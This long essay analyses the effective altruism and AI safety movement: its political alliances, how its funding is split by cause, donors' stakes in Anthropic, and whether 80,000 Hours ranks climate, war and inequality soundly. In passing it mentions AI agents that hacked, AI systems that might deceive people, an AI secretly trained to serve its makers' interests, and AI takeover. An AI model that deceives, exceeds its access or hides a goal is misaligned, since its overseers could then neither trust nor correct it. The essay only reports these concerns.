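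Some of these alliances have begun to form. In February 2026 Yudkowsky and Soares met Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator, at MIRI's offices in Berkeley. Soares spoke at the San Francisco protest the next month, although MIRI had decided in 2024 not to invest in protests as an organisation. Sanders's politics centre on opposing unaccountable billionaires, so he and MIRI can both object to what the AI companies are doing without agreeing about why. McCoy wants safety advocates to ally with organised groups of voters, because Congress will legislate on AI regardless and those who take part will influence the result. The industry is also organising through Leading the Future, a network of political committees that venture capitalists and AI executives support, which has reported raising more than $75 million.

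The danger of violence has made the choice of message more urgent. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house, and police arrested a 20-year-old who had written online about existential risk. He had reportedly posted on the forum of PauseAI, a campaign group, which condemned the attack. Transformer suggests that an attack like this may have been foreseeable once people sounded the alarm without first building a movement that could turn fear into political action. One case can't establish that, and Transformer adds that decades of dire climate warnings have not led to the violence one might expect if such messages reliably radicalised people.

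### Could the warnings speed up the race?

Ben Landau-Taylor, a writer with long-standing ties to the rationalists, argued in the magazine Palladium in 2025 that their strategy had failed. He blamed them for helping to create the companies they now fear. Peter Thiel, the first investor in DeepMind, met its founder at an event held by MIRI's forerunner, and Jaan Tallinn was another early investor. Landau-Taylor expected appeals to government to backfire too. He predicted that if campaigners convinced the United States that AI was the key to humanity's future, it would develop the technology for military purposes, as it had done with other powerful technologies for a century, rather than regulate it to a halt. He added that the campaigners mostly agreed only on slowing AI down to "buy time", and that nobody had a good argument for when human-level AI might arrive.

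Rationalists who discussed the essay on LessWrong replied that they wanted the time for technical research, which accumulates even if governments don't improve. One had lost hope that even a century of such research would be enough, and now thought it much more important to make people more intelligent, which Landau-Taylor also favours. Another said that few policy groups were working towards a pause, and that many sought transparency or laid groundwork for international agreements. On the uncertain date, one reader said that defences against asteroids are worth building even if no one knows when the next asteroid will strike.

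His prediction about governments is harder to answer. Fear of a military race was one reason rationalists had mostly stayed away from governments until a few years earlier, and the Trump administration's determination to beat China fits what he expected. MIRI's bluntness might help, because a government that believed superintelligence would kill its own citizens, whoever built it, would have no reason to race. But politicians may accept that AI will be immensely powerful without accepting that nobody could control it, which would give them a strong reason to build it before their rivals.

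## Where the movement's money and people go, and whether donors explain it

MIRI works only on superintelligence, but in 2025 the wider movement still spent far more on the health of the world's poor than on AI. Since then, the movement's largest funder has rapidly increased its AI grants. The movement's best-known careers adviser has almost stopped researching anything other than AI.

### Where the money goes

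More than seventy organisations raise or distribute money on effective altruist principles. In a memo for a summit of these groups, Moore (2026) estimated that about half of the money they moved in 2025 went to global health. About 30% went to reducing global catastrophic risks, such as those from AI and pandemics, up from about 20% in 2024. Animal welfare received about 10% and climate change about 5%.

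Moore also calculated the shares without the two largest organisations, Coefficient Giving and GiveWell. GiveWell looks for the most cost-effective health programmes in poor countries and funds them.

| Cause | All the money | Coefficient alone | Without Coefficient | Without Coefficient and GiveWell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global health | 50% | 35% | 70% | 40% |
| Catastrophic risks | 30% | 50% | 10% | 20% |
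| Animal welfare | 10% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Climate change | 5% | not listed | 10% | 20% |
| Other or unknown | 5% | 5% | 5% | 10% |

These figures are consistent if Coefficient handled about half of the money and GiveWell about a quarter. Half of Coefficient's money went to catastrophic risks, so on that estimate it supplied about five sixths of the movement's spending on them (25 of the 30 percentage points). Among the other organisations, the share for catastrophic risks fell from 20% to 10% in the same year. The smaller organisations gave a fifth of their money to climate change, while Coefficient and GiveWell gave it little or nothing.

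The estimates are rough. Moore sorted the money by cause with help from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and most of his data aren't public, so outsiders can't check the result. He also lacks good figures for several grantmakers, including the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, so the true share for AI may be somewhat higher. Because two organisations move about 80% of the money, a decision by either can change the overall split between causes within a year.

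AI's own share is smaller than 30%. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that Coefficient directed over $1 billion in 2025, including $351 million for AI safety and security. If Coefficient handled half of the movement's money, the total was about $2 billion, and Coefficient's AI grants made up a little over a sixth of it. Even if all the other money for catastrophic risks went to AI, except Coefficient's $65 million for biosecurity, AI's share would be just over a quarter. Even among Coefficient's grants, which Davis relied on, AI safety took about a third of the money in 2025.

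That share is rising. In September 2026 Coefficient announced that it expected to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety that year, about three times as much as in 2025. It had committed $352 million in August. Biosecurity had already received more than $150 million. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) explains that Coefficient's staff think AI could transform the world within a few years. They also expect a wave of new donors, and want charities to be big enough to use the money well when it arrives.

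Money for health is growing almost as fast as money for AI and biosecurity. GiveWell committed $418 million in 2025 and over $400 million in the first half of 2026, and it thinks the year's total may approach or exceed $1 billion, according to its *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). Coefficient has promised the $1 billion in the title for GiveWell's grants in the near term. Coefficient's AI and biosecurity grants came to $416 million in 2025, almost the same as GiveWell's total. If both organisations' forecasts are right, Coefficient's AI and biosecurity grants will reach at least $1.15 billion in 2026 and GiveWell's grants about $1 billion.

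So AI funding has not grown by taking money from malaria programmes. GiveWell expects so much more money that it has lowered the cost-effectiveness it requires of a programme from eight times its benchmark to six, which may allow about $90 million in extra grants this year. A critic can still object that every dollar for AI could have gone to health instead. GiveWell says that needs far exceed its resources, and more than four million young children die each year in poorer countries, most of them from preventable causes.

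### 80,000 Hours turns to AGI

The claim that AI is the only concern comes closest to the truth for careers advice. In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), 80,000 Hours announced that it would do "little to no investigation" of careers in areas unrelated to AI, and acknowledged that this would leave those areas more neglected. It would keep its old articles online and continue to list jobs in other areas, but with a higher bar for inclusion.

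Its staff now ask how much a piece of work would help the arrival of AGI go well, which is a broader test than whether the work is about AI. An article on engineered pandemics can pass if AI makes them easier to create, though an article on malaria almost certainly can't.

80,000 Hours said it made the change because AGI might plausibly arrive by 2030, few people were working on the risks, and there was still time to influence the laws and norms that would govern it. It has kept the strategy, but in early 2026 it replaced "by 2030" with "within the next decade" because it now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030.

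Some members were dismayed when 80,000 Hours (2025) posted the announcement on the movement's forum. One wrote that nobody could quickly replace an adviser that had spent thirteen years earning people's trust across many causes, and wanted 80,000 Hours to start a separate organisation for AGI. The member argued that if AI was five years from transforming the world, experienced people needed to be working on nuclear weapons and pandemics right away, whether or not they believed the forecast, and others should be relieving suffering in the time left.

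80,000 Hours replied that it might still create a second website. But it said it had to decide how to use its existing staff and readers, and its current site did not convey how urgent it thought AI was. It agreed that relieving present suffering was incredibly valuable, and said only that its own next efforts would do the most good if they focused on AI.

Another complaint was about how the organisation made the change. In *The recent pivot by 80 000 hours to focus on AI*, a young member described moving from clinical medicine to biosecurity after browsing the site's list of problems. The writer thought the new strategy might be right, but feared that newcomers would feel pushed towards AI before they were ready to question it. Advance notice would have given other careers advisers, such as Probably Good, time to fill the gap.

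A reader answered that 80,000 Hours had only made a longstanding focus official. The reader said that other causes did receive money, but that the movement's most influential people had always concentrated on AI and its introductory material had steered people the same way. The reader preferred an adviser that said so openly. This is one member's impression, but it resembles what Weiss-Blatt alleges about the years when the movement publicly emphasized poverty, though it would be hard to accuse 80,000 Hours of hiding its priorities now.

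### What members want

Members are divided over priorities. In the movement's 2024 survey, 35% of respondents called AI risk a top priority and 30% said the same of global health and poverty. About 70% put each at or near the top. Only 35% rated climate change that highly, and 38% would give it at most some resources.

Members also said in the survey how they would divide the movement's resources. On average, they gave about 37% to helping people in the near term, 35% to longtermist causes, including catastrophic risks, and 24% to animals. In 2025, the movement's donors gave a slightly smaller share to catastrophic risks than members wanted, a much larger share to health, and less than half the desired share to animals. This is evidence against the idea that rich donors have forced an interest in AI on reluctant members, although the growth of AI grants in 2026 may take them beyond what members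 wanted.

Members who described themselves as highly engaged lean further towards AI. They would give 39% to longtermist causes, while the rest would give 30%. Nobody knows how well the respondents represent the whole movement, but people on its fringes are probably less likely to answer, so the survey may exaggerate support for AI work.

Members could have come to favour AI because the arguments persuaded them, or because people who disagreed left. Rethink Priorities, a research group that analyses the survey, found in 2019 that 42% of members had changed cause since joining. Of these, 57% had moved away from global poverty and 54% had moved towards the long-term future, so nearly a quarter of all respondents had adopted longtermist causes after joining. These figures don't show why members changed their minds, because someone who hears good arguments for AI safety also sees that the field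 offers jobs and grants. The survey also leaves out everyone who quit.

Most members lean left, unlike the free-market libertarians whom John Horgan suspected of influencing MacAskill. In 2024 about 70% of survey respondents placed themselves on the left or centre-left, 12% in the centre and fewer than 5% on the right, while another 7% called themselves libertarians. But the centre-left has grown as the left has shrunk, and its supporters often want to regulate capitalism rather than replace it. The survey also records only current views, so it can't show whether belonging to the movement changed them.

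### The donors and their shares in AI companies

Most of Coefficient's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. Coefficient directed $1 billion or more in 2025, of which over $200 million came from other donors. Moskovitz invested early in Anthropic. In 2025 the couple moved their stake into a non-profit to avoid profiting from it personally, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. They have not named the non-profit. The transfer removes their private gain, but the amount available for charity may still depend on Anthropic's share price.

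Other large donors have had similar interests, including Jaan Tallinn, who held an early stake in DeepMind. *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*, a Swedish article in Dagens PS on Anthropic's stock market debut, notes that Sam Bankman-Fried's companies invested in Anthropic.

Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares. At the public offering price, those shares are worth $112 billion, fourteen times the $8 billion that Coefficient has directed since 2014. The fifth that the founders plan to keep would be worth an average of $4 billion each. That is more than their entire wealth in January 2026, before the company's value soared, when Fortune (2026) cited an estimate of about $3.7 billion each.

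That month, Dario Amodei warned that AI could concentrate wealth to a degree that "will break society". The pledge would greatly reduce the founders' fortunes, but seven people would still decide where $112 billion goes. Someone who objects to inequality because it gives the rich too much power could find that just as troubling.

Anthropic has also set up a Public Benefit Fund with 5% of its shares, and it matches employees' gifts of shares, in some cases three to one. The fund, employees' pledges and the company's matching gifts could be worth about $156 billion in total, according to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. The fund's first commitment is $200 million to study how AI affects workers. If Anthropic's valuation rises more than 50% above its level at the IPO, the fund may receive another 2% of the company.

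Little of this is certain. The founders can withdraw their pledges, and the share price fell below the offering price within a week. Most employees can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027. More than sixty current and former employees have signed the Giving What We Can pledge, but Anthropic employs about 5,300 people. Still, interviews with employees and charities suggest that much of the money will go to groups connected with effective altruism and AI safety.

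The prospect of these gifts is already affecting decisions, since Coefficient and GiveWell are both expanding partly because they expect new donors.

### Self-interest or sincere belief?

Donors could influence the movement in ways that help the AI companies they own, or they and the staff who advise them could simply believe in their ranking of causes. The two explanations predict different things:

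| | If donors protect their AI shares | If donors and staff believe in their ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Start of AI safety grants | After the donors bought the shares | Regardless of when they bought the shares |
| Causes unrelated to AI | Little money, or just enough for good publicity | Substantial money wherever it seems to do enough good |
| AI work they fund | Research and audits that companies find useful | Whatever seems likeliest to reduce the risk, including campaigns against the companies |
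| Laws for AI companies | Opposition, or support for rules that their own company can easily meet | Support for useful rules even if their shares lose value |

The timing suggests that the concern about AI is sincere. Coefficient began funding AI safety in 2015, before Anthropic existed, so the Anthropic shares cannot have caused the original interest. More likely, the belief that AI will transform the world led to both the grants and the investment, since it gives people reason to fear AI and to buy shares in it. Owning the shares could still affect later decisions.

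Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, also seems to have changed his mind in response to evidence. He spent most of his career there on health and other near-term causes, and at first doubted that AI safety was as important as his colleagues thought. In his March 2026 letter, he wrote that people who expected AGI soon had predicted events much better than he had. He also warned that AI grants might not rise dramatically in 2026, but within six months they were on course to triple. A sincere funder might react this way to rapid progress in AI. But Anthropic's value also rose several-fold in 2026, which would have given anyone with a financial interest in the company more reason to care about AI.

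The large health grants are evidence against the claim that donors use the movement only to promote their interests in AI, since distributing bed nets doesn't increase Anthropic's sales. But the grants are weak evidence of how donors choose between AI projects, because someone who gives generously to fight malaria can still be self-interested about AI.

The AI grants fit the suspicion better. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. It has also recommended more than $70 million for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might deceive people, and $68 million for Epoch AI, which tracks the technology's progress. Another $10 million will help a leading mathematician interest his colleagues in AI safety. All of this money pays for research or measurement, and none of it for a campaign to stop AI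 companies.

Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* predicts that PauseAI and MIRI will get little of the money from Anthropic shares, and that more will go to groups that test the company's models or help it to look responsible.

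A refusal doesn't show a funder's motive. The funder might think a pause is politically impossible, a protest group is badly run, or research does more good per dollar. Coefficient funded research long before it had any connection with Anthropic. Some of the research also embarrasses AI companies. Redwood's chief scientist, for example, helped investigate the hacking by OpenAI's agents, though a suspicious reader might note that OpenAI is Anthropic's main competitor.

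Anthropic's owners have acted on regulation in ways one would not expect from simple self-interest. The company gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports political candidates who favour AI safety laws. By March 2026 its employees had given about $400,000 to the campaigns of four such candidates. One AI safety researcher reported giving $129,000 to such politicians in 2025, more than he earned that year.

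But the laws might cost Anthropic less than they cost its competitors, as Dossier's warning about a cartel implies. A company that already tests its models and publishes the results can comply cheaply with a law requiring everyone to do so.

A law that stopped Anthropic from releasing its own models would be a harder test. Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and led the latest revision of its safety policy, favours measures that help companies reduce risk without slowing them down. In September 2026, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, which would hurt Anthropic much less than stopping alone. There is a safety argument for this approach, because a careful company that stops alone may lose its place to a reckless one, but shareholders would also favour it.

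The evidence is against the idea that donors invented the concern about AI to protect their investments. It is compatible with the narrower charge that their interests favour work with AI companies over campaigns against them.

Some of Coefficient's other grants pay for changes to laws and institutions, which bears on the charge that donors keep the movement from criticising capitalism. Coefficient Giving's *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) lists a California law that allows apartment buildings of up to nine storeys near frequent public transport. Grants for air-quality monitors appear to have encouraged Ghana's parliament to pass a clean-air law, and another grant supported a coalition that asked the European Commission for a larger aid budget. Socialists could welcome several of these reforms, but none of them challenges private ownership.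 Billionaires might prefer such reforms, but so might economists with no money at stake who think cheaper housing and faster growth help the poor more than challenging private ownership would.

### Telling pressure from agreement

A donor can change what a field works on without changing anyone's mind or giving anyone instructions. Suppose there are ten AI safety groups of equal size, five that want to halt AI development and five that want to work with the companies. If a donor who prefers cooperation pays for the second five to triple in size, three quarters of the field's work will support cooperation. Later, most jobs will be at those groups, and someone starting a new group will know which proposals are likely to get money.

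A donor could alter the balance of the field without telling any group what to think. An outsider who saw only the result might conclude that the donor had bought the groups' opinions, but the critics' complaint does not depend on proving that anyone was insincere.

Donors and charities may also agree because they come from the same community. Karnofsky co-founded both GiveWell and what is now Coefficient, and he is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. In February 2026 nearly thirty Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. Many people in this circle reached similar conclusions about AI before there was much money in it, so they might have agreed about cooperating with the companies even if none of them had become rich.

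Transformer warns that billions from Anthropic's employees could make one worldview even more prominent in AI safety. Coefficient had already said in 2025 that too much of the field's money came from it, and asked other funders to correct its blind spots. Transformer gets most of its funding from Coefficient, yet it published Elmore's accusation. This suggests that grantees can criticise their funder, but one example can't show how many others keep quiet.

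Better evidence would come from comparing what charities said before and after they received a grant, or from studying funders with no shares in AI companies. Moore's figures allow a rough version of the second. Organisations other than Coefficient and GiveWell gave the same share, about 20%, to climate change and to catastrophic risks. This doesn't show that owning AI shares makes donors neglect the climate, because people who care about climate change probably seek out organisations that fund it.

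A more direct test may soon be possible. Once Anthropic's employees can sell their shares, researchers could compare the employees' gifts with those of effective altruists who work elsewhere. If employees who hold many shares avoid giving to PauseAI while similar people without shares support it, self-interest will look like a more plausible explanation. But the difference could also arise because people who think AI companies should be shut down are less likely to take a job at one.

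A conflict of interest matters for charities that check whether companies' models are safe, even if everyone is sincere. Anthropic's safety policy recommends outside review by people with no financial interest in the company. But Karnofsky has pointed out that many Anthropic employees are part of the AI safety community and could become major donors to the non-profits that might review it. A reviewer who owns no Anthropic shares could therefore still depend on donations from people who do.

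Charities differ in how they handle money from AI companies and their staff. METR, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, refuses money from AI companies and their executives, and from anyone it works with directly on major decisions about risk. Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies. In March 2026 neither MIRI nor the Center for AI Safety had a published policy on gifts from AI companies' employees. A rule like METR's keeps donors' money away from the people who judge their companies, so no one has to work out the donors' motives.

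## Whether the rankings of climate, war and inequality hold up

Donors with selfish motives can still back the right causes, so the ranking has to be judged on the reasons for it. 80,000 Hours gave its fullest reasons for its ranking of climate change in October 2024, when it moved the problem out of its top group, and those reasons can now be checked against newer figures. Its rankings of war and inequality depend more on what it chooses to measure.

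### The climate figures since 2024

80,000 Hours argued that the world was already spending heavily on climate change and that progress had made the most extreme warming less likely. It thought the warming that remained was much less likely to cause human extinction than AI, pandemics or nuclear war.

80,000 Hours had good evidence of progress on climate change and thought it would probably continue. Between 2000 and 2010 global emissions grew by about 3% a year, a rate that would have led to roughly 5°C of warming by 2100. Projected warming under governments' policies was about 3.9°C in 2014 and about 2.7°C by 2024. Batteries and solar panels had become far cheaper, and electric cars had gone from 4% of new car sales to 18% in three years.

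The outlook has barely improved since. The 2026 warming figures below come from Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) and from the annual report of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), as summarised in Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). The finance figure is an estimate for 2025 by Climate Policy Initiative (2026), a research group.

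| | What 80,000 Hours cited in 2024 | Latest figure in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Warming by 2100 under current policies | 2.7°C | 2.7°C (Climate Action Tracker) or 2.8°C (UNEP) |
| Warming if governments meet all their pledges and targets | 2.1°C | 2.1°C |
| Climate finance per year | $1.265 trillion | $2.1 trillion |

Climate Action Tracker concludes that governments' collective action has stalled for five years. In 2024, 80,000 Hours also used the lower of two respectable estimates of warming. UNEP's estimate that year was 3.1°C, according to PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025). UNEP has since lowered its estimate to 2.8°C, partly because it changed its methods.

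80,000 Hours warned that progress might stall if Donald Trump won the 2024 election. The United States has since left the Paris climate agreement, and its emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than any other country's, according to Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century*. World emissions stayed close to their 2024 level. They have grown by an average of 0.8% a year since 2016, down from 1.7% between 1990 and 2015, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). Climate Action Tracker thinks a peak could be near, because clean electricity met all the growth in demand in 2025.

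80,000 Hours was too confident that progress on climate would continue. But its case rested on the risk of extreme warming, which seems to have changed little. Climate Action Tracker projects 2.2°C to 3.4°C of warming under current policies, close to the range of 2°C to 3.5°C that 80,000 Hours gave in 2024. 80,000 Hours also accepted then that the chance of 4°C was not negligible, and it still isn't.

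### How many people would die?

One of the projections 80,000 Hours cited was by the researcher Daniel Bressler, who estimated 83 million extra deaths by 2100 if the world warms by 4.1°C, and 9 million if it warms by 2.4°C.

Current policies lead to about 2.8°C of warming, which falls between Bressler's two scenarios. A straight line between his two figures gives about 26 million deaths at that temperature. That is probably too high, because deaths in his model rise faster as the world gets hotter, with the last 1.7 degrees accounting for 74 million of the 83 million. But even 26 million deaths over eighty years would average about 330,000 a year, roughly half the number malaria kills now. On this measure, 80,000 Hours was right to call climate change broadly comparable to the problems of global health.

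However, the 83 million deaths are from temperature alone, as ProPublica explains, and exclude deaths from drought, floods, war, disease and failed harvests. The Climate Vulnerable Forum, a group of countries at particular risk, projected 3.4 million deaths a year by 2100 if climate change continues unchecked. That is nearly as many as tuberculosis, diarrhoeal diseases, malaria and HIV/AIDS together kill today. The World Health Organization projected 250,000 a year between 2030 and 2050. The two projections cover different periods and different amounts of warming, but the gap between them is a reason not to rely heavily on any single total.

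Bressler's total is also a net figure. He subtracted the people milder winters will save from those heat will kill, and the two groups live in different places. Climate Impact Lab's *Adaptation Roadmap* (2026) projects that a warmer climate will kill an additional 600 people a year in Phoenix and 525 in Madrid, but 9,400 in Faisalabad, Pakistan. In parts of Scandinavia, temperature-related deaths should fall by more than 70 per 100,000 people, according to Eco-Business' *Heat inequality*.

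In a net count, a Swede who survives the winter cancels out a Pakistani who dies in the summer. This is reasonable if the aim is to know how many people will be alive. But the Swede's survival doesn't compensate the Pakistani's family, and people who think the highest-emitting countries have wronged Pakistan will want to count the deaths there separately. Since 80,000 Hours leaves injustice out of its ranking, its critics and its staff can agree on every figure and still rank climate change differently.

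### Is all climate work well funded?

The growth in climate finance appears to strengthen the case for ranking climate lower, since the world now spends about two thirds more than the figure 80,000 Hours used. But spending is still far below the $6.2 trillion a year, at minimum, that Climate Policy Initiative thinks the world needs by 2035, and its growth slowed from 30% in 2021 to an estimated 2–3% in 2025. Money for poorer countries may shrink. Official development aid fell by 23.3% in 2025, and NRDC's *Midway Through a Tumultuous 2026, Where Do We Stand* (2026) describes fears that climate aid will follow. The Indian government disputes Climate Policy Initiative's total in *Methodological Considerations on the Climate Policy Initiative's Global Landscape of Climate Finance*.

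The more serious problem for a donor is that they can learn little from a $2 trillion total about how well funded any particular piece of work is. The total includes $332 billion that households spent on things like electric cars and heat pumps, and buying an electric car does nothing to fund a group trying to clean up cement production. Climate Policy Initiative finds that most of the money for cutting emissions goes to energy, while agriculture, industry and waste together get a small share that varies from year to year.

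Suppose that one of these neglected areas causes a fifth of the damage from climate change and receives a hundredth of the money. If progress there is as easy as elsewhere, and returns diminish in the way 80,000 Hours assumes, an extra dollar does 20 times as much good there as an average climate dollar. 80,000 Hours has published figures that imply pandemics are 10 times as neglected as climate change, and others that imply they are 500 times as neglected. The area would rank above pandemic prevention on the first estimate but not on the second. The comparison would also have to allow for neglected areas within pandemic prevention.

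80,000 Hours accepts that good opportunities remain, and recommends the Founders Pledge Climate Change Fund to donors. One of its arguments against climate careers also doesn't apply to donations. Johannes Ackva, who makes climate grants, told 80,000 Hours that policy, technology and emissions might be largely "locked in" within 10 to 15 years. People tend to do their best work after a decade or so in a field, so a student who starts now may reach that point too late, but a donor can act this year. The forecast that counts against a climate career is therefore a reason to give to climate work soon, and a ranking made for people choosing careers is a poor guide for donors in this case.

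### Climate change as a cause of other disasters

80,000 Hours puts the chance that climate change will directly cause human extinction below one in a million, about the same as Toby Ord's estimate for an asteroid. Most critics fear instead that droughts, migration and failed harvests will lead to conflict between governments. 80,000 Hours gave no estimate of this indirect risk in 2024.

It replied that someone worried about a war between great powers could work on preventing one, for instance by making an accidental nuclear launch less likely. In its view, tackling a threat directly is usually better, especially when the indirect route is already well funded.

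An example shows why this reply is hard to dismiss. Suppose climate change is responsible for a tenth of the risk of great-power war, and the world spends $2 trillion a year on climate change and $10 billion on preventing such wars. Suppose also that doubling either budget would solve the same share of its problem. Because solving climate change would remove a tenth of the war risk and the climate budget is 200 times as large, an extra dollar spent on climate would do 1/2,000 as much to prevent war as an extra dollar spent on prevention directly. Choosing a climate project 20 times as good as the average would raise that to 1/100.

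But the example follows only one path from climate change to catastrophe. Cutting emissions saves people from heat and also slightly lowers the chance that governments under strain will mishandle pandemics or AI. 80,000 Hours considered the indirect risks mostly through the example of war, so its reply is weaker against critics who worry about several crises at once. Still, if there were five equally important paths, a dollar spent on climate would be worth 1/400 as much as a dollar spent on preventing war, up from 1/2,000. Climate change would rank first only if its effects on other risks were much stronger than this, or if spending on direct prevention achieved very little.

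Some people would add that climate models may be wrong and that climate change may be more dangerous than anyone expects. 80,000 Hours agrees this is possible but points out that models of AI or pandemics may be wrong too. Scientists have studied the climate for longer and can test their predictions against measurements, so a terrible surprise is probably less likely.

### Great-power war and other wars

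War between great powers is fourth on the list. 80,000 Hours used to list nuclear weapons separately, but merged the two because nuclear weapons are a large part of the danger of such a war. Civil wars and invasions of small countries are missing from the main list, and so is militarism, which John Horgan thinks should come before almost everything else.

The main reason for ranking great-power war above current wars is the number of deaths. 80,000 Hours observes that disease has killed far more people than war in recent history, and expects this to continue unless great powers fight each other. Even a small chance of such a war matters. If there were a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a nuclear war that killed two billion people, the average toll would be two million deaths a year, more than in any current war. This doesn't count the future generations who might never live.

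Comparing deaths from war with deaths from disease understates the harm of war. Armies destroy clinics and water supplies, and a child who dies of diarrhoea in a besieged city may appear in the statistics as a victim of disease. Wars also leave survivors injured, displaced or poor. A fuller count would bring current wars closer in scale to the problems on the list, but it would not show what another donor or worker could do to end those wars.

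80,000 Hours could also answer Horgan with its preference for direct action. Militarism is an indirect cause of nuclear war, so working on hotlines and arms control seems better than challenging the general belief that nations need armies. But 80,000 Hours considers climate change a poor indirect route partly because so many people already fund work on it, and this reasoning favours Horgan, since hardly anyone funds campaigns against militarism. The $2 trillion or more that governments spend each year preparing for war does count against such campaigns, but on 80,000 Hours' formula it makes the problem harder to solve rather than less neglected. The case against ranking militarism is therefore mostly a guess about tractability, which a funder could improve by paying for a few campaigns and studying the results.

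### Who pays to prevent nuclear war?

Nuclear risk is a test of whether the movement's funders follow their own reasoning. The MacArthur Foundation, long the largest private funder in the field, announced in 2021 that it would leave, and it ended its grants over the next few years. This was a severe loss because private donors were giving the whole field only tens of millions of dollars a year.

If private funding falls by a third, and returns diminish as 80,000 Hours assumes, an extra private dollar does one and a half times as much good as before. This estimate leaves out government spending, which far exceeds that of foundations on inspections, diplomacy and keeping weapons secure. But governments seldom pay independent experts to criticise their nuclear policies, so losing one foundation matters a great deal for that work.

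Some funders connected with the movement responded. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, hired Carl Robichaud, who had run the Carnegie Corporation's nuclear grants, and opened a fund for nuclear weapons policy. Founders Pledge, which helps entrepreneurs donate, started a fund for global catastrophic risks that also supports nuclear work. These efforts appear to have replaced only part of what MacArthur gave. The movement's largest funder, Coefficient Giving, has never made nuclear weapons one of its main programmes.

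If private donors give $50 million a year to reduce nuclear risk, the $352 million that Coefficient committed to AI safety in August 2026 would pay for about seven years of that giving. Climate philanthropy, at $6–10 billion a year, would be 120 to 200 times as large as nuclear giving.

Effective altruists do think about war differently from AI, though critics could take the gap in nuclear funding as evidence that they don't care much about war. In 2024, 80,000 Hours considered factory farming roughly as pressing as the risk from nuclear weapons. It ranked both below AI because it thought the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century might be a single-digit or even double-digit percentage. Foundations also have little influence over governments that own nuclear weapons. Both are reasons to spend more on AI, but the movement's response to nuclear risk still looks weaker than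 its own principles would recommend, because neither reason explains why a movement that looks for neglected problems left so much of the gap from MacArthur's withdrawal unfilled.

### A dollar at $500 and a dollar at $50,000

Effective altruists usually approach inequality by asking how much an extra dollar is worth to different people. A common assumption in economics is that wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income. Each doubling of income then adds the same amount of wellbeing, so going from $500 to $1,000 a year helps a person as much as going from $50,000 to $100,000. For a small gift, the rule is simple:

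**extra wellbeing from one dollar ≈ 1 / yearly income**

The result is 1/500 for someone living on $500 a year and 1/50,000 for someone living on $50,000, so the dollar does 100 times as much good for the poorer person.

A larger transfer gives a slightly smaller ratio. If the richer person gives $500 to the poorer one, the recipient's income doubles and the giver's falls by 1%. On the logarithmic scale, the recipient gains 0.69 and the giver loses 0.01, so the gain is about 69 times the loss.

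The ratio depends on how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as income rises. If that value fell in proportion to the square root of income, the dollar would be worth 10 times as much to the poorer person. If it fell in proportion to income to the power of 1.5, the dollar would be worth 1,000 times as much. In each case, the poor should come first.

This reasoning supports reducing inequality more strongly than critics sometimes acknowledge, because it favours taking money from almost anyone rich and giving it to almost anyone poor. Inequality within rich countries still ranks low, because a dollar does more good abroad.

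It should also change how effective altruists count the cost of climate change. 80,000 Hours reported models in which warming of 2°C to 3.5°C would make the world economy 1–10% smaller than it would otherwise be, and others in which the loss is around 20%. It added that growth should still make the average person much richer than people are now. In the most pessimistic of the standard scenarios, income per person doubles, so even a 20% loss would leave it 60% higher than today.

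But in a total for the world economy, a lost dollar counts the same whoever loses it. If a hundred farmers with incomes of $500 each lose a fifth of their income, the economy shrinks by $10,000, just as it does if one person with an income of $50,000 loses a fifth. On the logarithmic scale, the farmers' combined loss is 100 times as large. 80,000 Hours expects climate change to hit many of the poorest people hardest, so by its own reasoning about income, the models it cited probably understate the damage.

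### What the income calculation leaves out

The calculation measures what people can buy and leaves out the power they have over one another. Suppose a billionaire's yearly income doubles from $1 billion to $2 billion and nobody else's changes. On the logarithmic scale, the gain is as large as when a destitute person's income rises from $500 to $1,000. The billionaire's gain costs two million times as much, so no effective altruist would pay for it, but the calculation still counts it as an improvement. If the billionaire uses the money to buy newspapers and defeat politicians who would tax him, everyone else may be worse off in ways that income doesn't measure.

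An estimate that counts only workers' immediate gain in income gives a raise won through a union the same value as an equal gift from their employer. But union members can bargain again next year, while workers who depend on gifts have to hope their employer stays generous. An economist could include some of this difference by predicting the workers' future incomes. Critics such as Alice Crary would answer that being at an employer's mercy is bad even if the employer never cuts anyone's pay.

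The movement has recently begun to take power more seriously, though only in connection with AI. 80,000 Hours used to list "stable totalitarianism" among its emerging challenges, and now ranks AI-enabled concentration of power second on its main list. Its staff fear, among other things, that an AI's makers might secretly train it to advance their own interests while it appears to serve the public. The staff were unsure how likely a seizure of power was, but they thought additional people might do even more good working to prevent one than working to prevent an AI takeover, because so few people work on the problem.

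This brings the movement closer to its left-wing critics, since the people who might seize power include the owners of AI companies. But the concern is mainly about a future seizure of power, while the critics also object to power that employers, landlords and investors already have, most of which has nothing to do with AI. 80,000 Hours would regard a small group's permanent control of a country as a catastrophe, but not an ordinary system in which the rich usually get their way, because later generations could still change that system.

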